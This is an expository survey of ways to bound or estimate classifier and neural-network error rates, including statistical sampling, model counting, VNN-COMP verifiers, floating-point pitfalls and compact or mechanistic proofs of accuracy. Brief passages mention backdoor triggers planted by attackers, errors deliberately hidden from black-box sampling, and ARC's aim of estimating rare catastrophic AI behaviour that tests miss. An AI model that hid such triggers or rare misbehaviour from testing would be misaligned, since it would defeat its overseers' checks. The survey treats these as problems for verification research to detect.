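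PROVERO saves time by running easier tests first. Telling a share of 0.3 from one of 0.1 takes far fewer samples than telling 0.101 from 0.1, so PROVERO starts by testing whether the share is well below or well above the threshold. If neither test gives an answer, it halves the gap on each side of the threshold and tries again. It divides δ among the tests so that the total chance of a wrong answer stays below δ. When the true share is very close to the threshold, PROVERO needs about as many samples as the obvious method.

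PROVERO still needs many samples to rule out rare errors. Its first test for a "yes" succeeds only if no sample has the property, and takes 2 ln(1/δ′)/θ samples, where δ′ is that test's part of δ. This is twice as many samples as the rule of three requires. To show that a false-positive rate is below the 1.2 × 10^−9 required for partial orders on seven elements, PROVERO would need at least 5 billion samples at 95% confidence.

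Baluta and colleagues used the tool to study adversarial density, which they define as the share of inputs near a given image that the network misclassifies. They evaluated 38 networks, the largest with about 50 million hidden units, with the threshold and margin both set to 0.001. A "yes" therefore means, with 99% confidence, that no more than 0.2% of the nearby inputs cause an error, though an attacker may still be able to find one of those inputs.

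A classifier whose nearest error is further from an image than another classifier's can still have a much higher density of errors in the surrounding region. Density is the right measure for randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common label. Distance matters more against an attacker who searches for a single error. Baluta and colleagues found that the largest change at which density stayed low was usually a good guide to how large a change known attacks needed, but the correlation was only 0.39 for one attack on one network.

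### Failure rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

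They also rejected a popular workaround, which is to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the programs' outputs by voting. If the versions failed independently, multiplying their modest failure rates would give a very low combined rate. But different programmers can make the same mistakes, and showing that the versions rarely fail together would take as much testing as the original problem.

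In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an engineer considers all values of the failure rate λ equally plausible, then watches the system run for t hours without failing. The updated probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt) for a given λ, and averaging it over this density gives one half. After a year without failures, the engineer could therefore be only 50% confident that the system would run for another year without failing.

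One reply is that engineers seldom start from such ignorance. If they have good reason to think there is a 90% chance that the program contains no faults, passing tests can only raise that chance, along with the chance that the program will never fail. The argument then depends on the evidence for the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as good development practices could support the extreme reliability at issue. A correct formal proof could support it, as long as the specification is right and the proof covers the program in use.

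Flight software in real conditions has to be tested in real time, but a small classifier can run a million tests a second. Three billion tests then take 50 minutes, so random sampling can check for an error rate of one in a billion. Random sampling still has a limit, as the total orders on 13 elements show, but that limit depends on how quickly the tests run and on whether the tester can draw from a population where errors would be common.

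All of this assumes that nobody has deliberately placed errors where the tests will miss them. Black-box sampling cannot rule out a deliberately hidden error, because whoever hides it can make its trigger too rare for any feasible sample to hit.

### Bounds for a classifier chosen using the sample

The rule of three is for a classifier fixed before the test. Learning theory extends it to a classifier chosen from a list of H candidates because it fits the sample perfectly. A candidate with an error rate above ε passes m random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad candidate passes is therefore at most H·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

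m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With one candidate and δ = 0.05, the bound reduces to the rule of three, since ln 20 is about 3. With 100 candidates, the 3 becomes 7.6. The bound is a standard result in "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning theory, where δ is the chance of a bad outcome and ε is the error rate the user will tolerate.

The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so sampling can be practical even when that number is enormous. For example, suppose each candidate is a rule that combines up to 100 yes/no conditions with AND. A rule can require each condition to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3^100 possible rules. About 11,300 examples are enough for an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence.

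In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024), Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues use bounds for rules of this kind to decide when to stop testing a program. They treat each statement or branch in the code as a yes/no condition that records whether a test has executed it. They can then calculate, before running any tests, an upper limit on how many random tests it takes until further ones are unlikely to reach new code. They checked the limit on 7,198 pieces of Java code and on an autonomous driver in a simulator.

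Tests can reach all the code without finding all the errors. Walkinshaw and colleagues point out that several studies have found code coverage to be a relatively poor guide to how well tests expose faults. In a decision tree, for example, one input is enough to reach a leaf, but the leaf's label may be wrong for most of the other inputs that reach it.

PAC bounds also limit only the overall error rate, so they are little help when positives are rare, as Usman and colleagues point out. For partial orders on seven elements, even a classifier that always answers "no" easily meets a PAC guarantee of 99.9999% accuracy.

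## How far does counting reach for neural networks?

Model counters handled a decision tree with 196-bit inputs in minutes, but struggled with neural networks that had more than 16 input bits. A tree reaches its answer through one path of simple checks, while a neural network computes sums over many inputs, each of which adds many clauses to the formula. Most researchers who verify neural networks have therefore worked on the easier problem of checking whether any input in a chosen region of the input space breaks a chosen property.

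Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, extended this yes/no question to a counting question. A yes/no verifier returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. Counting adds information only when there is a counterexample, because there may be one violation or billions, and a developer with two failing networks can't tell which is safer. The counting version computes the violation rate, the share of inputs in the region that break the property.

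For the four-element task, the region could be all 65,536 strings and the property that the label matches the specification. The violation rate would then be 1 minus the whole-space accuracy. But most studies of neural networks use properties that don't define the correct label, such as robustness, which requires the label to stay the same when the input changes slightly.

### A binarized neuron as a constraint

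Counting has worked best for binarized neural networks. Each neuron in such a network receives bits, multiplies each by a weight of 1 or −1, adds the results and a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

A neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 when x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0. Adding 2 to both sides gives x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 ≥ 2. Since 1 − x2 equals 1 exactly when x2 is 0, the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of these three statements hold: x1 is 1, x2 is 0, x3 is 1. A rule of the form "at least k of these n statements hold" is a cardinality constraint, and every binarized neuron can be rewritten as one.

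This neuron accepts 100, 001, 101 and 111. Compared with the earlier three-bit specification, which requires at least two 1s, it has two true positives (101 and 111), two false positives (100 and 001), two false negatives (011 and 110) and two true negatives. Changing the second weight to 1 and the bias to −2 would make the neuron match the specification on all eight inputs.

In CNF, the neuron takes six clauses. Three require every pair of statements to include a true one if the output is 1, and three require every pair to include a false one if the output is 0. This method is impractical for larger neurons. With 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, it needs a clause for every set of 51 statements, or about 10^29 clauses, just for the case where the output is 1. Encoders avoid this by adding variables, but Yang and colleagues note that a network with a few hundred neurons can still produce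 a formula with millions of variables and clauses.

To encode a whole network, a program writes one constraint for each neuron and uses the outputs of each layer as the inputs of the next. It then adds a formula for violations of the property being checked. For robustness, this formula requires that the input differ from a given one in at most a set number of bits and that the network's output change. Each solution is an input that breaks the property.

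### Certified counts for binarized networks

Teodora Baluta, Shiqi Shen and colleagues published an early quantitative verifier, NPAQ, in 2019. They translated binarized networks into clauses and used approximate model counting to study robustness, fairness and hidden triggers planted by an attacker. According to Yang and colleagues, such methods were limited to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

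Yang and colleagues changed the solver so that it can store each neuron as a single constraint, without a long list of clauses or any extra variables. For each neuron, the solver counts how many statements hold and how many are undecided. Suppose the example neuron's output is 0 and x3 is 1. One statement already holds, and a second would make the output 1, so the solver immediately sets x1 to 0 and x2 to 1.

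They tested this on the 960 robustness queries from the NPAQ study, with a limit of 5,000 seconds:

| Counter | How it stores neurons | Queries counted | Counts with a checked certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak (exact) | Clauses | 424 | – |
| ApproxMC | Clauses | 770 | – |
| ApproxMC, writing certificates | Clauses | 663 | 41 |
| New counter | Single constraints | 868 | – |
| New counter, writing certificates | Single constraints | 832 | 827 |

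The new system produced checked counts for 86% of the queries, compared with 4% for the earlier certified system. Most of the difference comes from checking the certificates. The earlier system's counter finished 663 queries, but its certificates had to record a value for every extra variable, which made them too large to check in time. Without certificates, the improvement was only from 80% to 90%.

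The certificates rule out mistakes by the solver, but not an unlucky choice of random constraints, so the usual uncertainty of approximate counting remains.

The yes/no version of these queries, which asks only whether a violating input exists, was far easier. The new solver answered all 960 within 75 seconds each, and 125 of them had no violating input. The other 835 had at least one, but a yes/no answer doesn't give the number.

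### Measuring the unsafe part of a region

Most neural networks use fractional weights and inputs. At each neuron, many apply the ReLU function, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. A region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so a violation rate has to be a share of either the region's volume or the points on a grid.

A common way to check such a region is to calculate bounds on the network's output. Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and a small network computes

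y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are safe but loose, because the two terms can't reach their worst values together. We can't use them to prove, for example, that y is always at least −0.5.

Splitting the region once, at x1 = 0.5, is enough to prove the property for the whole region. If x1 is at most 0.5, the second term is at most 0.5, so y is at least −0.5. If x1 is at least 0.5, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 1, so y is again at least −0.5.

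The same procedure can measure how much of a region is unsafe. The bounds show that some boxes are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, while the rest remain undecided. The total volume of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the unsafe volume, and adding the volume of the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Further splits bring the two totals closer together. The set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is often called the preimage of those outputs, and the two totals are the volumes of an inner and an outer approximation of the preimage of the unsafe outputs.

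Marzari and colleagues turned this into an exact count on a grid, using any reliable yes/no verifier. For each box, the verifier searches for an unsafe input and then for a safe one. If it finds no unsafe input, the box's violation rate is 0%, and if it finds no safe input, the rate is 100%. If it finds both, the program splits the box in half and repeats the search on each half. In their small example, two inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 give 101² = 10,201 points, of which 8,951 (87.7%) were unsafe.

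The method runs the verifier many times, and each run may be slow. It has to keep splitting boxes that lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Halving the grid spacing roughly doubles the number of boxes on a typical boundary when there are two inputs, and multiplies it by about 16 when there are five. Marzari and colleagues found the method infeasible for even moderately large networks.

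CountingProVe approximates the count by following only one branch of the splitting. It samples some unsafe inputs, splits the box at their median so that each half has about the same number of them, and keeps one half at random. After s splits, the remaining box is small enough for an exact count, which the program multiplies by 2^s.

Each unsafe input has a one in two chance of surviving each split, so the estimate is correct on average. An estimate therefore has at most a 50% chance of being at least twice the true number. If the program halves its estimates and takes the lowest of ten independent runs, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the result is no higher than the true number. Applying the method to the safe inputs instead gives an upper bound on the number of unsafe ones. Marzari and colleagues report that it worked on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with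 five inputs and 300 neurons each.

### Hardness of the two questions

For ReLU networks, even the yes/no question of whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, as hard as finding a solution to an arbitrary logical formula. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017 and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026). For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its sum forward, or off, passing 0. If we knew a counterexample's on/off pattern, the network would reduce to a linear function, and an efficient algorithm could find the input. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible patterns. Alsmann and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of bits per number, if linear inequalities define the property.

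Marzari and colleagues showed that the counting version is #P-complete, like model counting. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks so that each solution of a formula corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast way to count violations would therefore also be a fast way to count a formula's solutions.

Very narrow networks may not be easier to check. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks with many layers, only a few neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. They encoded the values of a formula's variables as the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for "true" and 3 for "false", so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. Inputs starting with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and inputs starting with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a ReLU network, whose output can't jump,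 read the digit reliably.

| Neurons per layer | Only inputs that encode an assignment | Every input from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes/no question is easy | Yes/no question is easy |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | Yes/no is NP-complete, counting is #P-complete | Open |
| 4 | Yes/no is NP-complete, counting is #P-complete | Yes/no is NP-complete, counting is open |

"Easy" here means solvable in polynomial time. The result for counting with three neurons per layer covers only inputs of the special digit form, and Bournez and colleagues leave open whether it extends to all inputs. These results concern the hardest possible networks, so trained networks may be much easier.

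### Averaging a network's output by counting

Model counting can also compute a network's average output. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026), in *Fast Quadrature of Neural Networks via #SAT*, write the network's arithmetic as a logical formula over the bits of its inputs. They then add a whole number t, which starts from 0 and must be smaller than the output. If the outputs at four grid points are 0, 3, 1 and 2, there are 0 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 valid pairs of a grid point and a value of t. Dividing by 4 gives the average, 1.5.

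They tested this with the counter Ganak on three tiny networks whose output is 0 almost everywhere. For comparison, they also averaged the output at 2^27 random points, or about 134 million:

| Location of the nonzero region | Inputs | Error from counting | Error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 8 | 1.5% in 3.9 seconds | 47.6% in 5.1 seconds |
| Corner | 12 | 23.7% in 6.1 seconds | 100% in 7.5 seconds |
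| Centre | 8 | 46% in 5.4 seconds | 24.3% in 6.0 seconds |

With eight inputs, both nonzero regions fill about one ten-millionth of the space, so 134 million random points hit them about 13 times on average. With 12 inputs, the region fills about one part in two trillion, and every sample missed it. Counting should have its greatest advantage over random sampling under these conditions.

Even so, counting was less accurate than sampling in one of the three comparisons. The two regions with eight inputs have the same volume and similar shapes, and the expected sampling error is about 37% for both, so chance could explain most of the difference between the observed sampling errors of 47.6% and 24.3%. The error from counting rose from 1.5% to 46% because the network at the centre has 17 hidden neurons instead of one, which required a coarser calculation. The corner networks are also simple enough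 to average by hand. The experiments therefore show that the method works, but not yet that it is useful for networks of practical size.

Feischl and colleagues also prove that if the method used OpenAI's subexponential counting algorithm, its error would eventually shrink very quickly as computing time increased. That algorithm is impractical, and their experiments don't use it.

### A collision-avoidance network

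In *QuantifyML*, Usman and colleagues applied counting to a small version of ACAS Xu. The system receives sensor data about a drone and a nearby intruder, and chooses one of five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They used one of the original networks to label 324,193 inputs, then trained a smaller four-layer network on this data, which had a test accuracy of 96.0%.

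They then checked nine safety properties. Each one restricts the network's advice for inputs in a particular region. They compared the share of test inputs in that region that satisfied the property with the share of all inputs there, as estimated by ApproxMC:

| Property | Test inputs in the region | Satisfied on the test | Satisfied over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 100% | 73.56% |
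| 2 | 0 | – | 32.94% |
| 3 | 0 | – | 0.39% |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 5 | 4,063 | 99.98% | 100% |
| 6 | 146,243 | 96.12% | Timed out |
| 7 | 218 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 95.31% |
| 9 | 62 | 100% | 100% |

The test set had 162,096 inputs, but none were in the regions for properties 2, 3 and 4, so the high test accuracy did not reflect the network's failures there. The network violated property 4 on every input in that property's region, and property 3 on nearly every input in its region.

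Random sampling, however, could also have found these failures. A single input from the region for property 4 would have revealed the failure. For property 1, a random sample of 100 of the inputs the researchers counted would have included about 26 violations. Where a property held throughout its region, a yes/no verifier could have proved it without counting. None of the completed counts in this table clearly involves violations too rare for a sample to find.

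The percentages also depend on what counts as one input. For property 1, the counts add up to about 3.4 × 10^94. That is too many for five 32-bit numbers, which have only 2^160 possible combinations (about 1.5 × 10^48), but it fits five 64-bit numbers, which have about 2.1 × 10^96. Usman and colleagues don't name the number type, but they were almost certainly counting bit patterns of five 64-bit numbers, probably floating-point ones.

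Floating-point numbers are denser near zero. A 64-bit format has as many values between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1, and as many again between 1/8 and 1/4. Only about one in 1,023 of its values between 0 and 1 is above 1/2. If the network's inputs used this format, then 73.56% is the share of bit patterns that satisfy property 1, and the share of the region's volume could be very different. Neither share is the probability of a safe answer in flight. The 228 test inputs followed a different distribution from the counted ones, since a random sample of inputs with a 26% violation rate would almost never contain 228 successes in a row.

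The row for property 5 is inconsistent. One of the 4,063 test inputs violated the property, but the counter found no violations in the region. An approximate counter can misjudge a large count, but it shouldn't return zero when a solution exists. The C program that *QuantifyML* generated may have rounded differently from the original network, or the test and the count may have used slightly different regions. Running the C program on that input would help find the cause.

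Even this small network was near the limit of the method. The completed counts took between 14 and 68 minutes per property. The counters couldn't finish on networks for handwritten digits, even when a tenth of the pixels were fixed, which roughly halved the size of the formula.

### What yes/no verifiers can handle

Yes/no verifiers work on far larger networks. Their developers have compared them since 2020 in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a tool that guesses gains points only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

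The 2025 competition ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines output bounds with splitting, as in the example above, but its bounds are tighter and it processes many boxes at once on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026.

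The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and takes images with about 150,000 values. Its tasks cover small changes to an image, some to a single pixel. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool could verify it.

A separate test of α,β-CROWN gives a better idea of what is possible. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers specifically to be robust and easy to verify, and allowed the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. One classifier labelled 83.54% of small colour photographs correctly. For 66.04%, the verifier proved that the label stayed correct under any change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every colour value. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and each value can take up to five levels within that range, so one proof covers up to 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147.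 The verifier timed out on another 6.58% of the photographs for this classifier, and on 5% of the 60,000 checks across all six.

Those proofs cover an enormous number of images but only a tiny part of the input space. Checks of the whole space are still limited to much smaller networks. In the cersyve benchmark, for example, a safety property must hold for every possible state of a simple control system. The benchmark's networks have two to six inputs and about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

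Some competition tools can also give more than a yes/no answer. NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples for some networks, and CORA repeatedly shrinks a region that contains all the unsafe inputs. These sets could be a starting point for measuring a violation rate, but VNN-COMP doesn't score that.

### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Yang and colleagues note that tools in the competition have repeatedly given incorrect answers, and that ordinary neural-network verification still lacks a fully verified proof checker. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If one tool wrongly reports that a property holds, another can refute it with a valid counterexample, but if nobody finds one, the error may go unnoticed.

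Two benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU consists of networks built from 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without one, so the organisers know every correct answer. SoundnessBench contains some deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. Such tests are needed because some tools report that a property holds without proving it. One entrant, SobolBox, may do this after sampling outputs and finding no violation within the range they cover. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

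Verifiers can also be wrong about a program because they usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that the function never decreases would therefore not hold for the program.

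Rounding also depends on the order of operations, so two programs that run the same network may give slightly different outputs. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that these differences can invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. Binarized networks avoid the problem because their neurons only add whole numbers.

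Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so a tool could earn points for a counterexample to a property that another tool had correctly proved. Since 2026, the input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves to check the output, as Ladner and colleagues describe. If the output meets the requirement for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

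Another approach is to verify the network's actual code with tools made for ordinary software. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 examples, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the examples and incorrect ones for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For many of the smallest examples, the researchers had found the correct answer by trying every possible input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a program that checks a million a second can test them all in 72 minutes.

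## Can a model's accuracy be worked out from its weights?

A solver-based verifier splits up a network's inputs without needing to know how the network does its task. Some researchers instead study how a particular network works, then use that knowledge to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over a whole input distribution, or to estimate that accuracy. The true accuracy can't be below a proved lower bound, but the bound may be too low to be useful. An estimate from the weights has no such guarantee, but it may be much closer to the true accuracy, and it doesn't rely on a random sample of inputs.

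### Proving that a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

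These transformers have a single layer, and the researchers could work out what it does. A step called attention gives each number in the sequence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 40, 39, 7, the 40 gets about 77% of the weight and the 39 gets almost all the rest. The network then copies by raising each number's output score in proportion to its weight, so 40 gets the highest score and becomes the answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7^4 = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

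To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers wrote a program that takes a transformer's weights and returns a number. They proved that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the transformer's true accuracy, so it is a lower bound. If they have misunderstood the network, the bound will still hold, but it will be too low.

The theorem holds because the program assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. For example, according to the explanation, the order of the numbers hardly matters, but the program still works out how much harm the least favourable order could do. It counts a sequence as correct only if the model would still give the right answer in that case.

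The simplest program runs the transformer on every sequence. A much faster one, the "cubic" proof, uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the sequence 40, 12, 25, 7, for example, a mixture of 12 and 25 can't, roughly speaking, do more harm than the worse of the two alone. So if the network is right on sequences made up of 40, 7 and 12, and on those made up of 40, 7 and 25, it is right on this one too. The program only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, which gives at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations. It also saves work by reusing intermediate results.

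"Sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking even these combinations by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately. As with a verifier's output bounds, these worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose two parts contribute 10 − y and y + z to the margin by which the right answer wins, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −1 and 1. The y terms cancel, so the margin is never below 9. But the separate worst cases are 0 (at y = 10) and −1 (at y = 0 and z = −1), which add up to −1, too low to prove that the right answer wins. To fix this, the researchers average the second part over z, which gives y, and move that average into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second is at least −1, so the bound is 9 again.

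| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour a proof treats as unknown. Running the network on every sequence uses no explanation of how it works, so each of the 64 output scores for each of the 2^24 sequences counts as a separate unknown, which makes 2^30 in total.

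The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than checking every sequence, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic one, but it doesn't rule out that the network is wrong on three sequences in ten. A random sample would be better for someone who only wanted to know the accuracy. With 10,000 sequences, the standard error would be about 0.03 percentage points. The proofs are worth studying because they have no sampling error and the number of operations they need grows much more slowly than the number of possible inputs.

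### Small errors can make a bound useless

The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. In the table of attention scores, for instance, the main pattern is that larger numbers score higher. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a program could keep it and treat everything else as a small error.

The table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the computations a short proof is meant to avoid. If the program approximates each matrix separately, its bound must allow for the worst case, in which all the small errors add up. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. If the worst case is ten times the typical case at each of four steps, the final bound on the error is 10,000 times too large. In the transformers, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger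 than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Two of the strategies in the study proved an accuracy of only about 0.0003%, or 57 sequences out of 16.8 million.

Studying the network further may not solve this. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to build up from layer to layer. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

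The proofs can still help to judge explanations. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound was generally tighter for transformers that fitted the explanation better because their dominant attention pattern was stronger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case where such a test would be useful. Two teams had published contradictory explanations of a network trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes addition on a clock face. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four approaches to explaining networks and judged compact proofs to be a promising one. An explanation that leads to a tight bound with little computation must capture something real about the weights.

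### Estimates that need neither a proof nor a sample

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, worked on nearly the same task but did not require a proof. His network also finds the largest of several numbers, and he aimed to reasonably estimate the average probability it gives to the right answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, has since made such estimates its main research programme.

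ARC calls estimates worked out from a model's weights "mechanistic estimates". It has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the central rule is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 16 bits, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/65,536, or about 0.0015, because the analysis gave no reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, a mechanistic estimator needs to find the reason in the weights, or be given it, before it can extend that result to untested inputs.

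Sampling works well, but *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) explains that estimating without it could help with rare events. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, even if this is too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of all three is then 10^−18. Observing all three together would take about 10^18 samples, while measuring them separately would take about three million.

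ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In a simplified version, an estimator receives a network's weights and a short explanation of their structure. Given as much time as it takes to run the network on N random inputs, the estimator should have a squared error no larger than that of the network's average output over N random inputs. An explanation that just contained the answer would meet this requirement, so the full version requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

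*Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a circuit that takes 100 bits. A simple analysis predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true share is 49%, a gap too large to be chance across so many inputs. Parts of the circuit may reuse the same bits, which makes their outputs correlated, and the explanation can include this. Or it may be that only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then specify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations. The conjecture is, in effect, that every such gap has a cause that can be handled in one of these ways.

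### A network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each, for testing this idea. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these networks reads two numbers, x0 and x1, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten parameters. After analysing it, the researchers could write the weights for a perfect version by hand. In that version, the neurons end with the values ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1). The score for the first position is the first value minus the second, and the score for the second position is the reverse. With the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons end with 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

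The trained network is slightly off. Its second score minus its first is

Δ = a0·x0 − a1·x1,

where a0 and a1 are positive slopes that depend on which neurons are active. The answer is right if Δ is positive when x0 is larger and negative when x1 is larger. On a plane with x0 and x1 as its axes, there are six wedge-shaped regions, each with its own pair of slopes. In four of them, a few simple checks on the weights prove that Δ always has the right sign. The other two contain the line x0 = x1, where the network is only perfect if the slopes are equal. They match to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048.

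The error rate follows from this by geometry:

1. The network changes its answer on the line a0·x0 = a1·x1 instead of on x0 = x1.
2. If the slopes differ by one part in 2,048, the angle between these lines is half of that, or 1/4,096 of a radian.
3. The lines cross at the origin, so there are two thin wedges of wrong answers, with a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian.
4. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is equally likely to point in any direction. The error rate is therefore the wedges' share of the full circle: 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

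The calculated rate is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

ARC also uses what it calls surprise accounting to test whether an explanation is complete. Each check that could easily have failed adds to a total measured in bits. Here, 18 yes/no checks on weights and slopes add 18 bits, and the two close matches between slopes add 11 bits each, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. For this network, 40 bits is plausibly about right, since training probably had to make those slopes nearly equal.

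### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network that ARC studied in detail takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling.

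The next network reads ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for recognisable roles among its 16 neurons. One neuron approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Several others track the maximum with one number left out. These values are useful for the task because, if each number is left out in turn, the smallest of the resulting maxima is the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 7, the maxima are 9, 7 and 9, and the second-largest number is 7. The researchers used this principle to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was right 99% of the time.

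But the explanation covers only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and are harder to separate. The researchers also haven't accounted for the errors in their approximations, so they have no good estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights. Accuracy can instead be estimated by running the network on 10,000 random lists, which takes about 29 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop, and gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

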